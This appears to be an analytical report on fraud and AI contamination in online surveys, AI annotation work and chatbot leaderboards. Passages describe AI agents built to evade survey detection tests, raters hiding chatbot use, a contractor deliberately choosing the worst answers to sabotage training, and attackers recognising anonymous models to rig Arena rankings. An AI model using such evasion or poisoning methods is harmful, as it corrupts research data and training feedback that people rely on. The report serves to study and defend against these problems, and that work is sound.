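Accepting only people with a high approval rating from earlier work is risky in an opinion poll. Pew Research Center warns that requiring a rating of at least 95 per cent would tend to exclude people with lower cognitive ability or hardships that affect their work. A poll of the public should include their opinions, even if they make more mistakes than other respondents.

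### Why cleaner data gave a worse election result

Without a filter, the survey showed Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 per cent each. Trump had won 50 per cent of the vote and Harris 48 per cent, so the survey overstated Harris's margin by two points. Every filter made the result less accurate. Harris led by three points with trap questions, six with prescreening and seven with voter-file matching.

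Mercer attributes this to two errors that had been cancelling out. Harris voters were overrepresented among honest respondents, while bogus respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. Habitual yes-sayers favoured him by 30 points. Suppose honest respondents favour Harris by six points, but one respondent in six is bogus and the bogus group favours Trump by 30. The survey will show a tie (5/6 × 6 − 1/6 × 30 = 0), and removing the bogus respondents will give Harris a six-point lead.

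Bogus respondents don't seem to favour a particular party. Habitual yes-sayers in Mercer and Lau's survey claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points, but Mercer suggests that many of them name whoever won. In the 2024 survey, the order of the two main candidates was random, so they can't just have been choosing the first name.

This explanation fits the results for trap questions and prescreening better than it fits those for voter-file matching. Matching left a larger share of habitual yes-sayers in the sample, which should have helped Trump, yet it gave Harris her biggest lead. Harris voters may have been more willing to share their addresses, or easier to find in the database.

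A pollster who chose a filter by comparing its results with the election would have chosen not to filter. That would have been a mistake for most other questions, where no opposite bias offset the error from leaving the responses unfiltered.

### Fakers whom the audits don't count

The number of bogus respondents an audit finds depends on which signs it counts. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* reports that 15 to 19 per cent of people in the crowdsourced and opt-in samples, and 8 per cent in the address-recruited panels, said they were closely following news about a change to China's criminal procedure law, which the American media had barely covered. Counting these claims as bogus would have greatly increased the rates in all six samples, but Kennedy and colleagues used more flagrant signs to avoid mislabelling people whose answers were mostly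 genuine.

Even those signs can appear in honest people's answers. A few members of Pew's own panel said they lived abroad, but none had a foreign postal address on file. They may have been travelling or may have clicked the wrong answer, so the 1 per cent rate in address-recruited panels probably includes some innocent mistakes.

In the 2020 audit, the order of the options changed answers by less than one point on average, and the effect was no larger in the opt-in samples than in the address-recruited ones. In the 2024 survey, the average effect was seven points. Opt-in respondents may have become less careful, but Mercer also used different questions and counted only the largest effect for each one. At most 2 per cent of any sample in the 2020 audit claimed to use an invented website, while 6 per cent of respondents in 2024 claimed to use one called Fizzypress. Respondents in 2020 picked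 sites from a list, while those in 2024 answered yes or no about each site, a format that invites habitual yes answers.

Neither audit would detect a skilled faker. She could claim to live in Ohio, approve of some politicians and not others, deny having been to space and write a sensible sentence about the cost of living. Even if she invented every answer, Kennedy and colleagues would not class her as bogus, and she would not worsen any of Mercer's three measures. Mercer acknowledges that there is no direct way to know what share of bogus respondents each filter catches.

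Organised fraud can go unnoticed for years. In 2025, American prosecutors indicted eight people over a scheme to sell fabricated survey data from two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some of the defendants recruited people they called "ants", who posed as ordinary survey-takers for a nominal fee. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) dates the alleged fraud to 2014–2023. Op4G's customers included David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, who had first worked with the company more than a decade before he learned of the indictment. Three men have pleaded guilty, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire). Checks on individual respondents offer limited protection when the company selling the data helps to fabricate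 it.

Comparing results with an independent sample, as Pew did with the question about the Holocaust, can reveal errors even when every respondent looks genuine. SSRS, an American survey company, proposes using machine learning and a parallel sample of randomly recruited people to detect bad data in opt-in surveys. The parallel sample requires paying for at least some of the expensive recruitment that opt-in panels are meant to avoid.

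The written answers that Mercer used to measure quality may also become less informative. The researchers judged that AI had probably written about 1 per cent of them, but they could recognise AI text only when it had a distinctive, overly formal style.

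## Survey answers produced by language models

A relevant, fluent answer to a survey question used to be good evidence that someone had read the question, but a language model can now write one for almost any question in seconds. In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, an article for the survey platform CloudResearch, Moss recalls that asking people to describe the last meal they cooked would expose workers in click farms (businesses that complete surveys in bulk), because those with little English wrote something short or nonsensical. Now they can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its reply.

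Respondents can therefore pass a check on written answers with almost no effort. Those who copied from biographies of George Washington in Pew's 2020 audit would be much harder to spot today. Attention checks also work less well against language models. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that researchers designed these checks to catch people who were inattentive or had misunderstood, but language models are good at following instructions.

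### Help with answers, single surveys and whole accounts

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three cases:

- A person takes the survey but gets a model's help with some answers, usually the written ones.
- A person gives the link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, and the agent completes that survey.
- An agent takes survey after survey through an account on a managed panel, with no person involved and without the panel noticing.

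Pasted text is at most evidence of the first case. Demonstrating that an agent can finish a survey shows that the second case is possible. In the third case, the agent would also need an account that passes the panel's identity checks and builds up a believable history.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe participants' use of language models as a continuum from partial help to full delegation. They add that people who use no model may still answer differently because they suspect others of using one, or because they have picked up a chatbot's way of writing.

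### How many people get help, and what reduces it

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a research abstract. In July 2023, a larger team ran a follow-up study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025). They asked 168 workers to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and new ones by OpenAI's models, they estimated that about a third of the workers' summaries were machine-written.

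The classifier had no information about copying and pasting, but it labelled 55 per cent of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text and 9 per cent when the worker hadn't. This suggests that it was detecting real use of language models.

The researchers then randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups to test two kinds of countermeasure. Some workers saw a request not to use language models, and some faced a hurdle, either an abstract shown as an image or a page that blocked pasting. Without countermeasures, estimated use was 27.6 per cent. A direct request combined with either hurdle cut it to about 16 per cent. Asking only for a summary in the worker's own words had no detectable effect.

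Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model was a poor substitute for detecting it. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of model use, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, admitted it. Blocking pasting also makes the remaining users harder to find, because it removes one of the best signs of model use.

Whether this help does harm depends on what the organiser wants. Machine-written summaries kept 40 per cent of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31 per cent for human ones, but were much more alike. An organiser who needs good summaries might welcome them, but one studying how people summarise would learn about the model instead. Even among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those from workers who had received a direct request contained fewer keywords, possibly because the request reduced machine-assisted work that the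 classifier had missed.

Models are unusually convenient for summarising, so these rates may not apply to opinion surveys. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer an open-ended question, and about a quarter said they sometimes did. These figures cover people's behaviour across many surveys, so the share who use a model in any one survey should be lower.

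### The same survey on Prolific and MTurk

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured model use in an ordinary opinion survey. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 Americans, all with approval rates above 98 per cent, to answer questions about drones and privacy. The survey software recorded typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs.

A single copy or paste is weak evidence of language model use, since nearly a third of participants copied or pasted something. Xu and Malkin therefore suspected model use only when a participant copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every written question, or admitted using AI. They could not independently confirm these suspicions.

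| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The Prolific percentages correspond to four people, one person and nobody, so the request may have made no difference. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. On MTurk, 41 per cent of participants in the basic version had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

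Disabling copy and paste on MTurk didn't produce good data. The researchers no longer had the usual signs and had to judge each response individually, so the 27.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 83.7 per cent. In addition, 29 per cent of participants gave useless written answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The restriction may have stopped some people from pasting, but it gave them no reason to think about the question. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing participants to paste and recording when they do.

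Response time did not help detect language model use. Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but a filter for unusually fast responses would have missed most of the suspected users.

The survey also included a multiple-choice comprehension check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them, but only 67 per cent of participants suspected of using a model did, compared with 91 per cent of other participants. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, a check that models can pass can still catch people who use them only for the written questions.

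The check would be a weak filter by itself. Based on the percentages, rejecting everyone who failed it would have removed 15 of the 46 suspected chatbot users and 14 of the 153 others. The two groups also largely came from different platforms, with 41 of the suspected users from MTurk and 145 of the others from Prolific. MTurk workers might have done worse on the check even without chatbots.

The same caution applies to differences in opinion. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 30 per cent of the other participants wanted it deleted, compared with 11 per cent of suspected model users. If those rates held everywhere, measured support for deletion would be about 28 per cent in a survey where 8 per cent of people used a model, close to the true 30 per cent. At MTurk's rate of model use, it would be 14 per cent.

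### From possible to common

Xu and Malkin found no sign that any of their participants had used an agent. In February 2026, they tried three commercial agents on their survey, with 90 attempts each. Gemini's agent never completed it. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent completed none of 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed seven. The agents disclosed the use of AI when asked in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Asking participants not to use AI, and asking whether they did, is therefore worthwhile, although it offers little protection against someone who sets out to deceive.

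In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI agent passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. The dispute that followed is mostly about how often AI agents pass as human respondents in real surveys.

An early attempt to find AI agents in real data relied on response times. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) examined a reaction-time experiment with 39 Prolific participants. People's reaction times usually include a long tail of slow responses, and each time tends to resemble the one before. Several participants' times lacked one or more of these features and looked more like random numbers from a computer. *Online behavioral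 studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) replied that unusual times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team accepted that their evidence was insufficient but maintained that such studies were at risk.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile answered the original letter with their own field evidence, calling AI contamination "real and substantial" in their title. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. These signs can show that text came from elsewhere, but a person who pastes a chatbot's answer can leave much the same trace as an AI agent.

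Rothschild and colleagues, whose critique came after this letter, object that it gives no sign that the researchers used known ways to reduce AI help, so the rate it reports is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They also object that it omits the questionnaire, the sampling method and details of the analysis. Their main objection to Westwood's original paper is that completing one survey doesn't show that an agent can remain in a panel that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. They criticise him as well for withholding his code, which prevents others from testing the agent. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, adds that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people.

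The objection about panels is sound, since an agent would need to do more than pass attention checks. The objection about countermeasures is less convincing, because many researchers don't use any, and even the best combination in the 2023 experiment reduced estimated model use by less than half.

The critics also have a stake. Gordon, one of the five, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' manuscript in May 2026, and they released it themselves.

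Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from MTurk and at most 1 per cent from any other platform. The suspicious responses were poor and resembled the output of older scripts more than that of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

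According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 by people. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check the detector. His critics had made a similar objection about his own work because he withheld his code. Even with no false alarms among 124 people, the detector's false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4 per cent, and it may not detect agents other than the five it was tested on.

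### A test with people known to be human

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it measures how often real people fail detection tests. The researchers gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to samples from seven platforms. Some tests were useless, including those that more than 16 per cent of the in-person participants failed.

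The researchers kept five tests and counted anyone who failed at least one as possible AI. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed, compared with 6 per cent on Prolific, 11 per cent on CloudResearch's Connect, 20 per cent on Qualtrics panels and 41 per cent on MTurk. Prolific's rate did not differ reliably from the in-person rate.

These rates don't necessarily contradict the much lower ones in Gordon's study, because Gordon's figures were for agents, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who look up answers or paste text. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 people per platform.

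Suspicious responses affected the results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. Without the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the in-person average.

The true rates could be higher if some agents went undetected, so the researchers commissioned independent experts to build agents that would evade detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. They never caught the one agent whose designer had full knowledge of them, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. In an accompanying commentary, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn that cost may not deter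 such agents for long, because running AI agents is rapidly becoming cheaper.

Surveys with an open link may already be worse affected than panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised online in September 2025. The organisers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week, the total jumped to 2,334 responses, most of which they suspected AI had produced.

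### Checking the answer, the process or the person

Checks on the answer itself take little effort but easily become outdated. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites research in which software recognised machine-written answers with up to 100 per cent accuracy when researchers had tuned it to a particular question, but did poorly on other questions. Two of the more successful tests in Zhang and colleagues' study looked for things that people are unlikely to do, such as answering questions that need unusually broad knowledge or following instructions visible only to software. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest looking at all the answers together, since a growing share of agents would make the answers more alike even if each one looked normal.

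Process checks record how the respondent produced the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, typing patterns were the best single test and raised no false alarms among people tested in person. But some honest respondents paste in answers they drafted in another program, and agents may learn to imitate human typing. Publishing a test helps other researchers use it but also shows cheats what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly.

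Panels can also check a person's identity and history. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes a panel that requires a phone number from a major American carrier, details that match public records, a consistent location, and answers about age or family that don't change implausibly between surveys. An operator would struggle to meet these requirements with hundreds of accounts. Identity checks are much less effective against AI help, because a verified member can still paste in a chatbot's answers. In Mercer's comparison of filters, matching respondents to voter records left worse data.

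Westwood also favours this approach, and argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation already exists. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect a move towards video and eye-tracking, but warn that undocumented workers and political minorities may be among the most likely to refuse. Strict checks could therefore make a sample less representative, even if every respondent is human.

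Prolific and CloudResearch, which sell such checks, both say their systems detected every agent in their own tests. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* cautions that nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against determined attackers.

Random recruitment reduces the reward for cheating but doesn't detect it. Pew Research Center accepts that members of its address-recruited panel could use AI to answer, but argues that its limits on accounts and surveys stop them from doing it on a profitable scale. The limit on surveys matters more than the size of each payment. At $11 per survey, even an agent that cost $6.23 to run would make a profit, but with fewer than two surveys a month, that profit would be less than $10 a month. A member who finds a written question tedious could still ask a chatbot, because doing so saves effort even on a single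 survey.

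## Records and ratings from AI annotation work

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from outside firms, which recruit thousands of people to write, check and compare answers from home. These firms seldom publish how they control quality, so outsiders rely on leaked documents and interviews with workers, or look for signs of poor judgement in the few public datasets that record who gave each rating.

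### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, an American data annotation company, ran a programme called Bulba Experts, in which specialists were meant to help train Google's AI. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe contributors flooding the programme with "spam" during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The term covered gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning reasoning that a chatbot had written.

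Not all of this implies bad faith. Former workers told Inc. that the tasks often called for advanced degrees that contributors didn't have, and that nobody checked. Someone who doesn't know chemistry will also submit wrong answers to chemistry questions, even when trying hard. Better hiring might have prevented those errors, but checking effort more closely would not have.

Former contractors said many spammers were still paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. Some who lost their accounts came back using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text. Memos also called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

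Banning workers by country shuts out honest ones and is easy to evade. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which owners of American or European annotation accounts hire "taskers" elsewhere to do the work and split the pay. Vetting the account holder therefore reveals nothing about the person doing the task. The tasker also has less reason to be careful, because they receive only part of the pay. If the two split the money evenly, a bonus for good work has to be twice as large to cover the tasker's effort.

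Scale also "mistakenly banned" some contractors, according to company files that labelled contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Business Insider reviewed the files, and TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers that review.

Scale replied that Inc.'s story contained many inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. This doesn't contradict the claim that spammers got paid, since Scale could have paid for bad work and then discarded it. The dispute is about how much spam reached customers. Gibberish is easy to remove, but fluent chatbot text is much harder to spot, and the company's records can include only the spam it noticed. The documents and interviews are good evidence that Scale had a serious problem, but they don't show what share of the data Google received was bad.

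### When the company sets the pace

Raters may also hurry because their employer tells them to. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that people who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic had seen their time for each task fall from 30 minutes to 15 or less. Futurism's article about the investigation, *AI Grunt Work*, describes a rater who felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Even so, hurried ratings could mislead Google about which version of a system is better.

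*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a larger set of complaints. Of these workers, 69 per cent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limit. Skipping is better than guessing, but the tasks that take longest to judge then receive the least feedback.

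Time limits also affect pay. One worker for the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five, which would cut the survey's median wage of $15 an hour to $7.50. For anyone who needs longer, the limit turns an hourly wage into a piece rate, which draws effort away from accuracy, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

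A time limit also makes response time less useful for judging quality. If a careful rater needs ten minutes but has to submit after five, and a guesser waits until the limit to avoid suspicion, both will record five minutes. The company can't tell them apart by their times, and the careful rater's answer may not be much better than the guess.

Google's instructions may have encouraged guessing in another way. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, raters used to skip specialised content if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. That produces more ratings of specialised answers, but a rater who understands only the introduction to a medical answer may rate it highly for being well written.

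The survey can't show how common these problems are. The organisers piloted it with union members, then recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. It also measured whether workers felt rushed but not whether their ratings were wrong. Still, there is little doubt that tight limits exist, because workers at several firms describe them independently. In earlier Bloomberg interviews, summarised by Popular Science, Bard raters at Appen and Accenture described the same pressure. An annotation company could measure how much tight limits harm ratings by randomly giving raters five or ten minutes for the same tasks and comparing their answers with those of unhurried experts.

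### Raters who use AI

A chatbot can help a rater meet a tight deadline. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". Mercor, an annotation firm that had hired two of the three, said it forbids using language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one to complete a task.

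Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Unlike Scale's supervisors, they must not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. The instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and not to tell raters why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier for raters to hide it.

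Some raters who use chatbots know how to hide it. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises New Scientist interviews with people who use AI for annotation work. "Alice" said that only the most careless get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs. "Bob" broke the rules himself before he was promoted to a job catching others. His team used software that took random screenshots, and found incriminating folder names and chatbots open in other tabs. Screenshots would not catch someone who used a chatbot on a phone.

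"Carol" began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. Later she ran all her work through one. Strict checks may therefore encourage the AI use that companies are trying to prevent, particularly if workers don't understand what the company wants. Only 14 per cent of respondents to the union survey said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear.

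Keeping those standards secret makes them harder to game, but it also stops honest workers from improving. In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and Krista Pawloski, an MTurk worker, complained that the platform, to keep scammers out, never explains suspensions. A company could keep its signs of AI use secret and still explain mistakes in the ratings. Hettiachchi and colleagues used visible golden questions to explain such mistakes, and the workers who saw them became more accurate.

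A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage training. This is a rare first-hand account of someone trying to corrupt a model instead of just saving effort. Picking the worse answer does more harm than picking at random, because each vote for it cancels a careful one. But one anonymous account isn't enough to conclude that sabotage is common, and the contractor wasn't sure the sabotage made much difference.

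### When the same rater gives different answers

Preference data can reveal problems that nobody at the annotation company has noticed. Ghafouri and colleagues arrange ratings on a scale from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what someone values, to settled preferences. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, fall in between. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for measurement artifacts, which are ratings that result from confusion or inattention.

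Researchers searched PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, for people who had scored the same reply to the same message more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
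| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that just repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The classification depends heavily on the content of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about the reply to a greeting, and they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and inattention could also explain some of these cases.

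### Testing whether carelessness explains it

A second dataset allows a better test, because the same people rated both easy and difficult material. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people on Prolific to score how harmful 150 prompts (requests to a chatbot) were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same except for their wording.

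| Subject of the pair | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Someone who chose scores at random would differ by more than 30 points on 49 per cent of pairs, whatever the subject. If a tenth of raters did this, it would explain the 5 per cent on the Goldman Sachs pair but only about five of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair, so random clicking can't be the main cause.

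Skimming could still explain the difference in scores between the two reactor prompts. The prompt with the higher score mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other referred to maximising power output and manipulating boron levels. A rater who glanced at both might notice the danger only in the first, but a careful rater who knew nothing about reactors might do the same. Since the average fell by 15 points, many raters must have reacted to the wording in the same way. On the app pair, individual scores changed almost as often, but the changes cancelled out in the average.

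### How much changes without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6 per cent for reversed majority verdicts also came from *PluriHarms*, but their appendix supports a smaller one. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts, or 7.3 per cent. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two.

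The paper also presents the 13-point gap between the two halves as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points, because everyone rated the same prompts.

Even these smaller effects may not apply to ordinary preference data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64 per cent from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. When raters are almost evenly divided, a small shift can change the verdict, and even removing half of the raters at random would change some verdicts.

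A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't compare repeated answers. It takes the variance of a rater's scores on all the prompts about one theme, such as self-harm, and divides it by the variance of her scores across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

Suppose five prompts on one theme range from harmless to very dangerous. One rater treats the whole subject as dangerous and gives scores of 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, with a variance of 14. Another scores each prompt on its details and gives 10, 40, 60, 80 and 95, with a variance of 896. If both raters have a variance of 900 across random sets of prompts, the ratio of theme variance to random-set variance is 0.02 for the first and about 1 for the second. The second rater looks as inconsistent as someone clicking at random, although she may have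 read more carefully than the first.

This could also explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores. People who consider entire subjects dangerous tend to give high scores that vary little. The lower scores of "inconsistent" raters are therefore weak evidence that careless people underestimate harm. A company that removed these raters might lose some of its most discerning ones.

### Different causes need different remedies

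Before removing a rater for being inconsistent, a company needs to know why her answers change.

| Cause | What the company would expect to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She also makes mistakes on easy questions | Reward careful work, or remove her if it continues |
| A difficult question | Her answers settle down with more time or clearer criteria | Allow more time, split the question into parts or ask a specialist |
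| No opinion | Her answers still vary, and she chooses "no preference" if she can | Offer that option and leave those answers out of training |

The wrong remedy for inconsistent ratings can fail to help or make them worse. A bonus for consistency encourages a rater who has no opinion about a greeting to repeat her last score from memory. Removing people who struggle to rate answers about reactor safety leaves those who confidently judge by the first alarming word. If a five-minute limit is causing the inconsistency, a replacement rater will be under the same pressure.

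Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with repeated questions, which should make up 5 to 8 per cent of each person's work and come at least 20 questions apart. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can show that a rater's answers are unstable, but not why, so the company would also need some easy questions and a "no preference" option.

### An audit of raters' working conditions

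The work itself may also change a rater's judgement over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a lasting change in a rater's attention or emotions caused by working conditions and other pressures. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example after reading many accounts of abuse, may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

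If a share f of ratings comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the supportive answer by δ, that answer's overall share of the votes rises by f × δ. For illustration, if f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47. Like other shared biases, this shift would not average out.

The paper proposes five predictions and a way to test chatbots for the expected style, but reports no results from raters or models. Only one prediction directly concerns raters, namely that they will prefer unconditional support more strongly as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing it requires work histories that annotation companies keep private.

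The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, on 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. It could show whether the measures of emotional style work, but not whether strained raters caused that style. One reason is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training, so the pilot would mostly test the influence of an AI judge.

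Raters' judgement may not drift much, since Hata and colleagues found that the quality of MTurk workers' annotations stayed very stable over long periods. But a rater could remain accurate on factual questions while her taste in emotional replies changed. An annotation company could check for this by showing raters the same comparisons at the beginning and end of a shift. To find out whether distressing material causes the change, the company would have to randomly vary how much of it raters see. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such experiments need ethical review because they could traumatise participants again.

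## Effects of poor feedback on AI rankings and trained models

Visitors who vote on public AI leaderboards have even less reason to be careful than paid raters. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores and ranks the models by score. Voters aren't paid, so they have no financial reason to rush, but someone who came for free answers also loses nothing by voting without reading them.

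### Random votes on a leaderboard

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated voters who don't care. They treated the ranking from about 55,000 public votes on 64 models as correct, replaced a share of the votes with random ones, and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
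| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10 per cent of votes were random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. Random votes favour no model, so luck probably decided which way each one moved. Suppose a model has 1,500 votes and 150 of them become random. About 75 votes will change, and the model's gains and losses will typically differ by about nine wins, which moves its win rate by 0.6 percentage points. That could be enough to move it several places in the crowded middle of a ranking. A model with 50,000 votes, 10 per cent of them random, would typically move by only 0.1 points.

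The simulation is therefore most informative about models with few votes. It can't show how unreliable the real ranking is, because nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are careless.

Finding those voters is difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to assess answers to open-ended questions. On most measures, the students agreed little more than chance would predict, so disagreeing with other voters is poor evidence of carelessness. The researchers suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models instead, because people who disagree about individual answers often agree about which models are better.

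*3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar check on a leaderboard for AI-generated 3D objects. The check tests whether each user's votes depart from the consensus by more than chance could plausibly explain, and it flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. The threshold is so strict that, if ordinary users agree with the consensus 70 per cent of the time, a random voter would have to cast roughly 100 votes before the test had an even chance of flagging them. The test will therefore miss someone who votes carelessly five times and leaves.

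### A few well-chosen votes

Deliberate votes do more damage than random ones. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the votes to a target model, each of the three models they targeted rose by at least four places. On the real site, an attacker has to recognise the target's answers, since voters don't see the models' names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that an attacker could do so with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and could then alter a simulated ranking with about a thousand votes.

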